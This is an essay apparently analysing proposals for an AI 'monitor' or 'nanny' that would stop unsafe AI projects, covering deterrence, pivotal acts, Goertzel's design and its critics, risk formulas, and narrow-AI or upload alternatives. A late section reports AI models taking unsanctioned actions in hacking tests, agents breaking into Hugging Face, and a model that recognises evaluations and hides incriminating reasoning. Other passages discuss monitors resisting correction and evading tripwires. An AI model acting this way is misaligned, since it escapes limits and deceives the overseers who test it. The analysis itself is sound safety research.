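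The proposal also depends on states being able to see one another's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. A state that underestimates a rival's progress may act too late, and one that overestimates it may attack a project that posed no threat.

Escalation is a further danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that developers could make their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also says deterrence could slow development of the most advanced systems for a while, but is implausible as a way to halt AI progress permanently. Even so, it considers deterrence a promising strategy, because a state that holds back its rival this way must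 accept the same limit, so neither has to race.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to the critics by restating the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely with or without a deterrence policy, and the useful question is how to make them less dangerous. This is a strong answer to anyone who assumes that there would be peace without such a policy. The stabilising measures answer the particular criticisms less well. Openness about data centres helps with detection only at sites that a state has declared. With an agreed ladder of escalation, a rival would know how a response would grow, but not which advance in AI would trigger it. Putting data centres in remote places reduces the number of people a strike would kill, which may also make a strike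 more tempting.

Deterrence also does little to stop a small, hidden third party, which may not know about the threat or may expect never to be found. Deterrence is a much greater threat to the monitor's own builder. A system designed to stop every other AI project is the clearest example of the advantage that other states would want to prevent, and they could not be sure that its builder would use it only for safety. They would have reason to sabotage the monitor before it was able to protect itself or anyone else. The builder could offer rivals a share of control, or work in secret and hope to finish before they noticed. Secrecy would make sense only if the finished monitor could quickly secure its position against opposition.

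### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky calls such a decisive step a pivotal act, meaning a single action, carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents other people from building an unfriendly AI that destroys the world. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that the first developers to succeed would need to perform one. Even if powerful actors all held back, the falling cost of AI would eventually let weaker ones build the dangerous system. He suggests that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others could do so too.

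His standard example is "burn all GPUs", the processors on which developers train most AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power the task requires, partly because he expects every real option to be politically unacceptable. Tiny machines that tracked down processors all over the world would have to work in a very complicated environment and would be needlessly difficult to make safe.

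Yudkowsky then argues that no weak, safe system could perform a pivotal act. If a weak AI could perform one, people could do so now without AI, but they cannot, because other actors of similar strength oppose them. The AI must therefore be able to do things its builders could not work out for themselves, and such a system is not safe merely because it is weak. Its designers also could not easily confine its abilities to the one task. Yudkowsky compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. They could not practise the whole act, since people would notice the first failed attempt to burn every GPU.

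The weakest step is the claim that people could already do anything a weak AI could. Governments have been able to close data centres by force for decades, but they lack agreement that they should and reliable information about where to act. A modest system that supplied this information might make agreement easier, even if it could not overpower anyone. Yudkowsky, who has little faith in persuasion, says that using a chatbot to spread scientifically literate arguments would be "cool" but would not stop a rival laboratory six months later. He is probably right about that example, but evidence that governments could check for themselves would be stronger than a chatbot's arguments.

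Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had already objected in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that merely planning a pivotal act makes everyone less safe. He imagines a company that plans to shut down all its competitors by force, whether by hacking, destroying hardware or making threats. It would have to hire people who accept a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not trust it, and its staff would come to distrust one another as the company grew. If it did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. As people changed jobs, competitors would learn of the plan, fear for their own safety and take more risks to get ahead.

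Critch agrees that the first safe AI would not protect the world if others could go on to build unsafe ones, but he does not think its developer must be the one to stop them. Before reaching that point, a company would probably have other surprising capabilities that it could demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but he thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

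John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubted that demonstrations would be enough. In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he pointed out that governments had seen frightening results from gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and had not banned it. He thought AI would be harder to ban, since its dangers are less obvious and its profits much larger. He also complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without considering the years of fear and hostility leading up to it.

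Wentworth is right that the comparison matters, but he gave no calculation to support such a large difference. About a year later, a critic reviewing *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* conceded that the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, but still expected no ban.

Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but that a careful developer able to perform one should do so. The commenter thought this would not encourage a race, since careful developers should be equally happy for any other careful developer to act. That argument depends on developers recognising one another as careful, which rivals rarely do. The compromise also leaves the decision to whichever developer is most confident in its own AI, so the unilateralist's curse applies.

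In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch developed his alternative, in which several states and companies would each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", with much more secure computers everywhere and a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He thought a gradual process involving many institutions would be safer than one laboratory changing the whole world at once, though he did not claim it would succeed.

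In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He argued that a vague plan can sound less frightening than "burn all GPUs" even if it isn't. Another commenter raised a problem for any automatic monitor. Software that recognises rogue AIs from worldwide data would have to be large, complex and regularly updated, so a superhuman hacker could probably get into it. The rogue AI could then keep the alarm silent until it had moved to machines the pulses could not reach. Someone in the same discussion asked about false alarms, and whether a system in the United States would fire on a computer in China or Russia.

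Critics also questioned whether a single act could be enough. One commenter on Critch's first post pointed out that burning every GPU would not prevent people from making more, so the act would have to include a lasting way of stopping them. Another argued that factories, machinery and supply chains take time to build however intelligent the designer is, and that a government could seize the company's offices or bomb them in the meantime. A third argued that all governments would then regard the company as an enemy and start rebuilding their chip factories, so the company would need an AI that could defeat every army and then either govern the world or persuade its governments to cooperate. The commenter wrote that making an AI that could do all this safely seemed "not much easier" than making a fully friendly one.

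## Whether the monitor would have to be a friendly AI

Goertzel proposed his AI nanny because he thought a safe guardian would be much easier to build than a friendly AI. If he was right, a careful developer could build the guardian first and work on friendly AI later. If he was wrong, the developer would have to solve most of the friendly AI problem before it was safe to switch the guardian on, and the guardian would save very little time.

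### Goertzel's design

The nanny is a general intelligence somewhat above the human level. It draws on surveillance systems all over the world and controls a huge number of robots. It also has connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings. Its designers give it an explicit list of goals, and it takes whichever actions it calculates will best achieve them. Goertzel listed seven:

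- a strong inhibition against changing its goals;
- a strong inhibition against quickly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to give up its power to a cleverer AI after no more than 200 years;
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a mandate to stop people developing any technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals;
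- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
- a mandate to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

He called this a simplified sketch of a class of systems, and a real nanny might lack some of these features. Only the mandate to prevent threatening technologies makes the nanny a monitor. The mandate to end disease and shortages would make its job much larger, and the remaining goals limit what it may do or for how long.

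Goertzel, who described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, did not much like the idea of an AI nanny. He defended it as he would defend government, as something offensive that human nature makes necessary. His argument for trying to build one has five premises.

1. Nobody can practicably halt the rapid advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
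3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI, or any other technology, with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity (the radical change that would follow once machines far surpassed people).
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a value judgement, and he regarded the other four as likely but uncertain. He supported the first by predicting that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Anyone who thinks a treaty could stop AI development would reject that premise. The fifth is hard to reconcile with the 2012 journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which allows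 for a nanny that prevents the Singularity for ever. That version responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have abandoned the effort.

The fourth premise is the disputed one, and building the nanny is pointless if it is false. Goertzel thought it was common sense. He thought Yudkowsky's kind of friendly AI would need "astounding breakthroughs" in mathematics and science, while human-level AI might arrive through moderate breakthroughs and ordinary engineering. In 2011 he thought people could build a nanny in a couple of decades if they tried hard enough, and he cited the Manhattan Project as an example of what such an effort can achieve. His design avoids the two things he considered hardest, an AI that radically redesigns itself and one that is massively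 more intelligent than its makers.

### Why a safe monitor might be nearly a friendly AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon took the opposite view in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), arguing that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. The reasoning is that the nanny must understand much of the world, including how AI works and what people are likely to do, to find and judge hidden projects. Nobody can list every dangerous project in advance, so it must act on its own judgement in situations its designers never considered. To stop a powerful state's project, it must be strong enough that the state cannot stop it first, and then its designers probably cannot overrule it either.

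A superintelligent monitor would have to act correctly without outside help. It would need good aims, it would have to interpret its instructions as intended, and neither its aims nor its interpretation could get worse while it was running. A monitor that failed to meet these requirements would be an unfriendly AI connected to the world's cameras and robots. A friendly AI has to meet the same requirements, so designers who could build a safe monitor would already have solved most of the problem they were trying to postpone.

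Goertzel's own list of goals is a good test of this reasoning, and some readers applied it at the time. Althaus (2011) quoted the list in *LINK*, a LessWrong post, and asked whether anyone who could create a nanny could probably create a full friendly AI too. Most replies were critical. One commenter, jimrandomh, saw some merit in the idea and went through the goals in detail.

The effect of the mandate to prevent threatening technologies depends on how the nanny interprets it. Taken literally, the mandate covers an off-switch, since the nanny cannot achieve its other goals if someone switches it off. As jimrandomh pointed out, it also covers the more intelligent AI that is supposed to take over within 200 years, which nobody could build without research and prototypes. Shulman replied that Goertzel probably meant only unauthorised or unsupervised work. Most people would read it that way,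 but the designers would have to make sure that the nanny interpreted this and every other goal on the list as intended.

The rule about majority opposition is harder still. According to jimrandomh, whether people object to an action often depends less on the action than on how it is presented, which the nanny could influence. It could also choose actions too complicated for people to understand, or split an objectionable plan into steps that each look innocent. After some years, most people might trust the nanny so much that they no longer objected to anything it did.

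The rule could also prevent the nanny from doing its main job. The nanny might discover that a popular company's next AI is dangerous, for reasons that few people can follow. If a strong majority opposed closing the company's data centres, the nanny would have to leave them open. Goertzel could reply that people would agree to the closure if they understood the danger, but the nanny would then have to work out what people would want if they understood more than they do. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar, a specialised AI that would work out a combined system of values for humanity, and Goertzel had dismissed it as extremely speculative.

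The nanny's mandate to keep an open mind about its goals struck jimrandomh as a "security hole". A nanny that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones, including some from people who want to misuse it. For example, suppose ten of every 1,000 suggestions it receives identify real mistakes. If it accepts 90 per cent of those ten and 1 per cent of the rest, it will adopt nine good corrections and about ten bad ones. He thought the mandate might work if the nanny listened only to a small group of exceptionally trustworthy thinkers who kept their sanity and values into extreme old age.

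The limit on the nanny's intelligence also has a gap. Another commenter, MinibearRex, noted that an AI smarter than a human could presumably write another AI smarter than itself. Goertzel's wording restrains the nanny from quickly changing its own intelligence, but not from building a cleverer assistant. An assistant that shared the nanny's goals would not threaten them, so the mandate against threatening technologies would not rule it out either. Karnofsky and Tallinn had discussed the same point, and Tallinn thought an AI might set off an intelligence explosion by programming another AI, without improving itself.

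Even a nanny that never changed could start to behave differently, because its goals depend on concepts such as "disease" and "human", and the world those concepts describe will change. The 200-year term makes this more serious. If the nanny had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting to misread a goal disastrously, the chance would be about 1 per cent over ten years but about 18 per cent over 200 years (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Partly for this reason, jimrandomh thought freezing an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard, but only for a shorter period during development and testing.

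Vladimir Nesov argued that an AI nanny seemed harder to build than a friendly AI, because the usual difficulties apply and the designers also want it to grant a specific wish. He had a point about Goertzel's nanny, whose mandate to abolish disease and scarcity raises almost every question about human welfare. But he seems wrong about monitors in general, because a system that only had to prevent training runs above a certain size would have a much simpler wish to fulfil than the happiness of humanity. Nesov also complained that the idea was so vague that ordinary AI projects could adopt the name without changing what they did.

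### Goertzel's replies

Goertzel had already heard the claim that a nanny is harder to build than a friendly AI, and he found it "wholly implausible". He thought that keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically improved itself raised difficult problems that might have no solution, and that solving them would still leave engineering problems nobody could foresee. He considered a nanny "merely" a very difficult, very large project. This is a strong reply to Nesov but a weaker one to Muehlhauser and Salamon, because a nanny that never modifies itself can still have the wrong goals or misunderstand the right ones.

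He was also asked why the nanny would not decide to become a dictator. He answered that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. Most of his critics could accept this, because they were worried about a nanny that faithfully pursued the goals it was given, with results nobody intended.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing for survival with others of about the same strength, while his nanny would have no equal. But an AI can benefit from more resources even without competitors. A nanny told to prevent dangerous technologies would do this better with more cameras, more computers and fewer people able to interfere.

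He conceded most on precision, agreeing that nobody could specify the nanny's goals perfectly and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to consider whether it was misinterpreting them. If someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny had started work, when nobody could undo the mistake, his whole answer was "Oops". He advised getting a feel for how the nanny behaved before giving it too much power.

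Goertzel accepted that the difficulty of turning an AI into a nanny depends on how the AI works. He thought it would be manageable for systems with explicitly stated goals, such as OpenCog, a project he worked on. He expected more trouble with an AI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers understood little of what happened inside it. Developers of today's leading AI systems also understand little of what happens inside them. These systems are large neural networks that acquire their behaviour through training, and they have no list of goals that developers can edit. Goertzel's case for his fourth premise is therefore weaker if the first very capable AIs resemble current ones.

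Will Newsome, another commenter on LessWrong, suggested that the two sides were imagining different machines. Goertzel pictured an AI that was partly like a person and would interpret instructions sensibly, while his critics pictured a program that would follow them literally. Current language models learn from human writing and usually understand what an instruction means, which supports Goertzel's view. But a system that understands an instruction may still not act on that understanding.

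### Tallinn's three cases

Tallinn came to a similar problem while discussing a "limited oracle" with Karnofsky, rather than a monitor. This was a system that became very good at predicting the results of actions without improving itself. On 13 May 2011 Tallinn wrote that any such system would fall into one of three cases.

1. The oracle cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought that it was then not really more powerful than its creators, so there was no takeoff.
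2. The oracle can predict the effects of such changes better than its developers can, and it makes the changes to become more powerful. This is the classic fast takeoff.
3. The oracle could improve itself but does not.

Tallinn at first attributed the third case to protective mechanisms that limit the oracle's resources or its ability to examine itself. Karnofsky did not see why an oracle needed them, since a program could calculate a prediction and print it. Two days later Tallinn revised the case to cover an oracle that refrains for any reason, but he still considered it unstable because somebody could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked it what to do and then did it. His example was a program that kept asking which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

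The same three possibilities apply to a monitor. If it could not judge changes to its own design, it probably could not judge someone else's unfamiliar design, though it might still be useful for narrower work such as counting chips. If it improved itself freely, it would be a self-improving AI, and only a friendly one would be safe. The third case is a powerful monitor with a fixed design, such as Goertzel's nanny. But the nanny would not need an added master program, because the mechanism that selects its actions already is one. Its safety would depend on the goals that guide that mechanism.

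Karnofsky thought that adding a master program would probably turn an oracle into an agent. He pointed out that a program that could only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a working body. A nanny with a worldwide force of robots would not have that limitation.

Tallinn also asked what an oracle would do with a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If it preferred a future in which it had found the answer, and understood physics better than people do, something would have to prevent it from causing damage while it searched. Karnofsky answered that a prediction is only a calculation, and that people can imagine the consequences of an action without performing it. The program he sketched used fixed data. His answer is reasonable for an adviser, but a monitor cannot work with fixed data, because it must keep checking whether anyone, anywhere, is building an unsafe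 AI. It could always answer with more confidence if it had another camera or computer.

One of Tallinn's proposed safeguards would be particularly hard to use on a monitor. He wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden automatic mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. A good monitor would be skilled at finding hidden systems, so its builders would have trouble hiding a tripwire from it.

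### Which parts of friendliness a monitor needs

Dividing the problem of friendly AI into parts clarifies the dispute. Some parts apply fully to a monitor, and others only under certain conditions.

| Requirement | Friendly AI | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goals | needed | needed for as long as it runs |
| Correct interpretation of its orders | needed | needed, especially for orders about when and how to intervene |
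| Acceptance of correction | useful, but less important if its values are right | needed, because its goals will leave things out |
| A full theory of human values, or a reliable way to learn them | needed | partly needed, to avoid serious harm while it does its job |
| Safety under self-improvement | needed | not needed if its intelligence stays fixed and it builds no successors |

A monitor would have to decide how much harm it may do, but it would not need a full theory of human values, because it would not have to decide what makes a good life. Suppose it could stop a dangerous project only by cutting power to a district that includes a hospital. If it minimised expected deaths, it would accept up to 80 million deaths to remove a 1 per cent chance that all 8 billion people would die. If its designers told it never to risk a life, it might let the project finish. Most people would want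 something between these extremes, which the designers would have to specify or teach. The monitor could ask people in difficult cases, but waiting for an answer would take days, and it might have only days to act.

The first three requirements also conflict. A monitor with stable goals will tend to resist changes to them, since it would achieve less of its current goals if someone gave it different ones. If it accepts changes readily, its goals are only as stable as the judgement of the people who can change them. A designer would want it to accept legitimate corrections and resist all others, so it would have to tell the two apart. A friendly AI with the right values would need less correction, so this part of the problem may be harder for a monitor.

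Holding the monitor's intelligence constant would avoid the problem of keeping it safe as it improved itself, but only until a rival caught up. Goertzel's inhibition applies to rapid changes, so the monitor could still change slowly, or people could upgrade it in stages and test it after each one. But each upgrade could alter its goals or how it understood them. Upgrading it many times over 200 years would raise the same problem the inhibition was meant to avoid, though more slowly, which would give developers more time to notice mistakes.

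The most convincing position lies between Goertzel's and Nesov's, and is close to jimrandomh's. A system with one limited task is easier to make safe than one that must promote everything people value. But if it also has full control of the world, it poses most of the same difficulties as a friendly AI, even if its intelligence never increases. It matters a great deal how much easier the monitor is to make safe, because an unsafe monitor could be worse than no monitor.

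### Comparing the risks

Suppose a monitor has a chance q of causing a disaster itself, through bad goals or misinterpretation, and a chance m of failing to find or stop any given project in time. As before, there are n independent projects, each with a chance p of causing an irreversible disaster if nobody stops it.

If the monitor is safe, a project causes a disaster only when the monitor misses it and it would have been disastrous anyway, which has a probability of p times m. The chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − (1 − pm)ⁿ. Adding the chance that the monitor is itself the disaster gives

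total risk = q + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − pm)ⁿ).

If 100 projects each carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the total risk without a monitor is 63 per cent. With a monitor that misses 10 per cent of the projects and has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous itself, the total risk is about 28 per cent, so on these numbers it would be better to build the monitor. The two risks are equal when the monitor's chance of being disastrous is about 60 per cent. In general, they are equal when q = 1 − ((1 − p)/(1 − pm))ⁿ, where q is the chance that the monitor is disastrous, p is the risk from each project, m is the share of projects the monitor misses, and n is the number of projects.

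The table shows what happens with other values. In every row, the risk per project is 1 per cent and the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous.

| Projects | Share the monitor misses | Risk without a monitor | Risk with a monitor | Value of q at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 21% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 28% | 60% |
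| 100 | 50% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| 300 | 10% | 95% | 41% | 93% |

With only ten projects, the monitor more than doubles the risk, so the case for a monitor depends on whether there are many unsafe projects or a few very dangerous ones. The table also suggests that a builder should spend extra effort on making the monitor safe rather than on catching more projects. With a hundred projects, halving the chance that the monitor is disastrous, from 20 to 10 per cent, lowers the total risk from 28 to 19 per cent. Cutting the share of projects that the monitor misses from 10 to 1 per cent lowers the total risk to 21 per cent.

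The formula assumes that the projects are independent. In the earlier correlated example, either every project carries a 10 per cent risk or, much more probably, none carries any, and the total risk from a hundred projects without a monitor is about 10 per cent. If the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous in either case, it raises the total risk to about 25 per cent. But the facts that make other projects harmless might make the monitor harmless too. If the monitor could be disastrous only when the other projects could, the total risk would be about 7 per cent, slightly lower than without it.

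The first of these results seems more relevant to Goertzel's nanny. An ordinary unsafe AI would have to gain power before it could do irreversible harm, and if self-improvement is slow, it might never gain enough. The nanny's builders would give it surveillance and robots from the start, so it could be dangerous even if self-improvement is slow.

A second assumption is that the monitor is in place before any project runs. If 20 of the 100 projects finished before it was ready, the total risk would rise from 28 to about 40 per cent. This gives a builder a reason to hurry, but hurrying may increase q, the chance of a disastrous monitor. If more testing would delay the monitor until 20 projects had finished, it would be worthwhile only if it reduced q from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent or less. The formula also treats each missed project as no more dangerous than it would be without a monitor,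 although people who relied on the monitor might relax their other precautions. It does not count false alarms, lost freedom or other harms short of disaster.

None of these probabilities is known, and the main disagreement is about q. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, a monitor is about as likely to be disastrous as an attempt at friendly AI, so a developer might as well attempt friendly AI. If Goertzel is right, a monitor is much less likely to be disastrous, although the nanny only postpones the attempt. Suppose an attempt now would have a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and 200 years of research would reduce this to 10 per cent. With a nanny that has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and the same 100 projects to watch, the total risk including the eventual attempt is about 35 per cent. The nanny would therefore be safer than an attempt now, but not if an attempt now had a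 30 per cent chance of disaster.

### Whether current systems stay within their limits

Developers are already trying to keep much weaker AI systems to the actions and targets that the people in charge have permitted. A monitor would have to stay within such limits too, while having far more power. The evidence from 2026 on how well current systems do this is mixed.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of hacking ability, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the activity, and two actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these actions, but hacking tests are more likely than most work to encourage them,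 and a count of incidents does not show how often they happen.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI trained its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to respect safety restrictions more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. It also tested its existing safeguards against the incident and concluded that those it used for its public products would have prevented the attack. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said that models that can do more by themselves have to be more trustworthy, and that the company had taken particular care to teach Astra "to stay in bounds of what the user intended". According to OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

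Transformer pointed out other findings in OpenAI's safety document for Astra that make these results less reassuring. Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it might behave well in order to pass. It is also much harder to monitor than earlier models, and can manipulate the reasoning it displays to hide incriminating information.

This matters because testing is the main way for a builder to reduce q. Suppose again that a new monitor has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, that a safe monitor always passes the builder's test, and that the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe monitors that do not recognise it. If the monitor cannot recognise the test, passing reduces the chance that it is unsafe to about 2 per cent. If an unsafe monitor recognises the test 80 per cent of the time and always behaves well when it does, passing reduces the chance only to about 17 per cent. In the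 example where testing delays the monitor until 20 projects have finished, testing would be worth the delay in the first case but not in the second.

A company can retrain or withdraw a model that fails its tests as long as it controls the model. The builder of a monitor would lose that option once the monitor was powerful enough to do its job, so nearly all the testing would have to happen before then, on a less powerful system than the one that would eventually be in charge.

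## Whether narrower systems, or many of them, could do the job

A superintelligent monitor is dangerous because it could outwit the people who tried to correct it, and nobody else would be strong enough to restrain it. Several writers have looked for a defence that avoids one or both of these problems. Some would have narrow AI, or a copy of a human mind, do the monitoring. Others would have governments enforce a treaty, or rely on many capable AIs to restrain one another.

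All of these would probably catch fewer projects than a superintelligence could, but a safer monitor can miss more projects and leave the same total risk. In the earlier example of 100 projects, a monitor that missed 10 per cent of them and had a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous itself left a total risk of about 28 per cent. A weaker monitor with only a 5 per cent chance of being disastrous would leave the same risk if it missed 27 per cent. If it missed half, the total risk would be about 42 per cent, still lower than the 63 per cent without any monitor.

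### Monitors built from narrow AI

In 2019, Turchin and colleagues drew up a scale with Goertzel's nanny at the top. At the bottom is a worldwide surveillance network with little intelligence, which would only enforce a ban on self-improving systems. Next comes an AI that an international project trains on a huge store of data, so that it depends more on recorded knowledge than on reasoning. Above that is a network of narrow AIs that acts as a police force. Turchin and colleagues hoped to find a level at which the system was strong enough to control research and weak enough for people to control.

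Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* gives the fullest account of the police force. Turchin assumes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so by ordinary engineering standards nobody should build one. But one developer's restraint would not stop the others, and he thinks only powerful AI could watch them all. He therefore proposes a system that lacks general intelligence and draws its power from enormous amounts of data and the resources of a state.

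Turchin expects such a system to begin inside the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the American National Security Agency (NSA) or a Chinese equivalent. Such an agency has money, sensors, secret data and mathematicians, and it can read everything that civilian researchers publish without publishing anything itself. He models the system on the codebreaking machine that Alan Turing designed in the Second World War. The machine let the Allies read German messages, and he argues that it also showed them they were ahead, because an enemy with similar machines would have switched to harder codes. This matters because a country that overestimates its lead may start a war it cannot win.

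Under the plan, a state gains a decisive advantage, knows it has one, and uses it to take over the world. It then sets up global surveillance of AI research, biological threats and nuclear weapons, and finally either bans advanced AI or develops it slowly by some safe route. Turchin says he does not recommend this and is only describing the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He calls the plan potentially immoral and accepts that it amounts to starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only a superintelligence could guarantee. He would prefer a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thinks even that would need AI police.

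The AI police would install instruments in every research centre capable of dangerous work and look for early signs of it. Turchin's example is software from the data-analysis company Palantir, which the New Orleans police used to identify potential criminals by their social connections and then watch them more closely. He thinks the AI police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots, though he worries about one at the centre, among the people who run the system. He suggests a decentralised version, in which everyone can see what everyone else is doing, but does not develop the idea.

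A narrow monitor makes the first condition, that the monitor exists in time, easier to meet, because agencies could start with tools they already have. It also makes half of the fifth condition easier to meet, because software that matches patterns in purchase records has no aims that could go wrong as it grew more capable. The other half, that the monitor's commanders do not abuse it, becomes much harder to meet. Turchin expects that anyone who took over the world this way would more likely have nationalist or sectarian goals than a wish to prevent superintelligence. He also fears a "mafia state", in which officials use the system for private profit, and a permanent totalitarian government whose opponents turn to catastrophic terrorism.

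Recognising a dangerous project would be harder too. A bank's fraud detector learns from thousands of past frauds, but nobody has a record of even one hidden project that was about to produce a self-improving AI. A narrow system could flag large purchases and unusual electricity bills, but it would have little evidence to work with if the danger came from a small team's new idea.

Turchin thinks an advantage from narrow AI might last no more than a year, so its holder would have to act soon. Some kinds of narrow AI would also be useless for policing. A state that could read all its rivals' messages could use that access to find AI laboratories, but a program that excelled at nuclear strategy could not find them. Turchin says only that the holder of such a program would have to invent something else quickly. The new world government might then fail to foresee later dangers if it kept to narrow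 AI, but moving to more advanced AI would bring back the original problem of control.

### A human mind as the monitor

*First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft by Turchin, proposes using a human upload rather than a general intelligence designed from scratch. An upload is a human mind copied into a computer by scanning a brain in enough detail for software to reproduce how it works. Nobody has made one. Turchin sees the control of AI as a problem in which a weaker agent must control a stronger one without being able to state its own values exactly. An upload already has human values and understands instructions in context. People also have long experience of how human minds go wrong.

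He thinks an upload would find it hard to improve itself because it would consist of about 10¹⁵ bytes of tangled code, far too much for a mind with human working memory to grasp. He also estimates that running it a thousand times faster would raise its performance only by about the logarithm of a thousand, between three and ten depending on the base. A monitor would gain more from speed than that suggests. An upload running a thousand times faster than a person could do nearly three years of reading in a day, and separate copies could each study a different suspect site. That would help the monitor recognise projects and stop them in time.

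The candidate would train for years in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, and would have to accept that other people would copy and restart them many times. The scan would kill them. Turchin knows of nobody suitable, and warns that a person who looked ideal might be a psychopath. He would prefer a council of uploads to a single one, and would surround each with narrow AI to record its thoughts, moderate its emotions, detect mental illness and prevent unauthorised copying.

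He lists many objections himself, including that people with power tend to abuse it, that an upload might feel like a prisoner or a slave, and that a small copying error might produce a mind with values that were almost human and still terrible. He answers that testing would reveal such faults, because a flawed superintelligence might destroy the world the first time it ran, but a flawed upload would not. This is reasonable for early faults, but at a thousand times normal speed the upload would gain a thousand years of experience in one year in office, and nobody knows how a human mind would change over that time.

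The first condition is the main obstacle. Turchin concedes that the technology lags badly, since researchers had known the wiring of a nematode worm's tiny nervous system for decades and still could not model it properly. As a substitute, he suggests building a working model of the brain from machine-learning components and adjusting it until it behaves like a chosen person. He admits that if the model were too simple and effective, it would be the kind of general AI he wants to prevent. Uploads would also be vulnerable to theft. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report the worry that an attacker who seized the computer running an upload could replace the upload with a mind loyal to the attacker, perhaps without anyone noticing.

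### People with better tools

Turchin thinks a group of people with narrow AI, probably inside an agency such as the NSA, is more realistic in the near term than an upload. Years earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* whether such teams could become strong enough to delay or block general AI, for instance by making a world government possible. On 13 June Tallinn described the probability of this as "nontrivial but significantly below 50%".

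His reason was that narrow systems leave their users open to attack where the systems are weak. A team might have an AI that designs weapons better than any human but only ordinary skill at judging people. A rival could then bribe an insider or trick the team into attacking the wrong target. The more kinds of attack the team has to resist, the more fields its AI must master, until it is hardly narrow.

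Karnofsky replied two days later that the AI he had in mind did not have to be narrow. He expected some team of people and AI to make the institute's research redundant, and on 22 June he called this outcome "overwhelmingly likely". But he pointed out that such a team would not have to stop anyone. It could use its tools to work on friendly AI and quickly surpass everything the institute had done.

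Karnofsky's forecast would come true even if the team only wrote better papers, so his confidence is no evidence that a human team could police the world. Tallinn's estimate is about a monitor, but he offered it as an opinion, without a calculation. He also doubted that Karnofsky's team would appear on its own. The narrow AI developers he had met were usually unaware of the safety problem, so they might have the tools but no reason to use them for safety.

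The leading AI systems of 2026 are general. A single model can write software, find security flaws and hold a conversation, so a team that used one would have fewer of the gaps that worried Tallinn. The team would also lose much of the safety that narrowness offered. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went out of bounds even though their task was fairly narrow.

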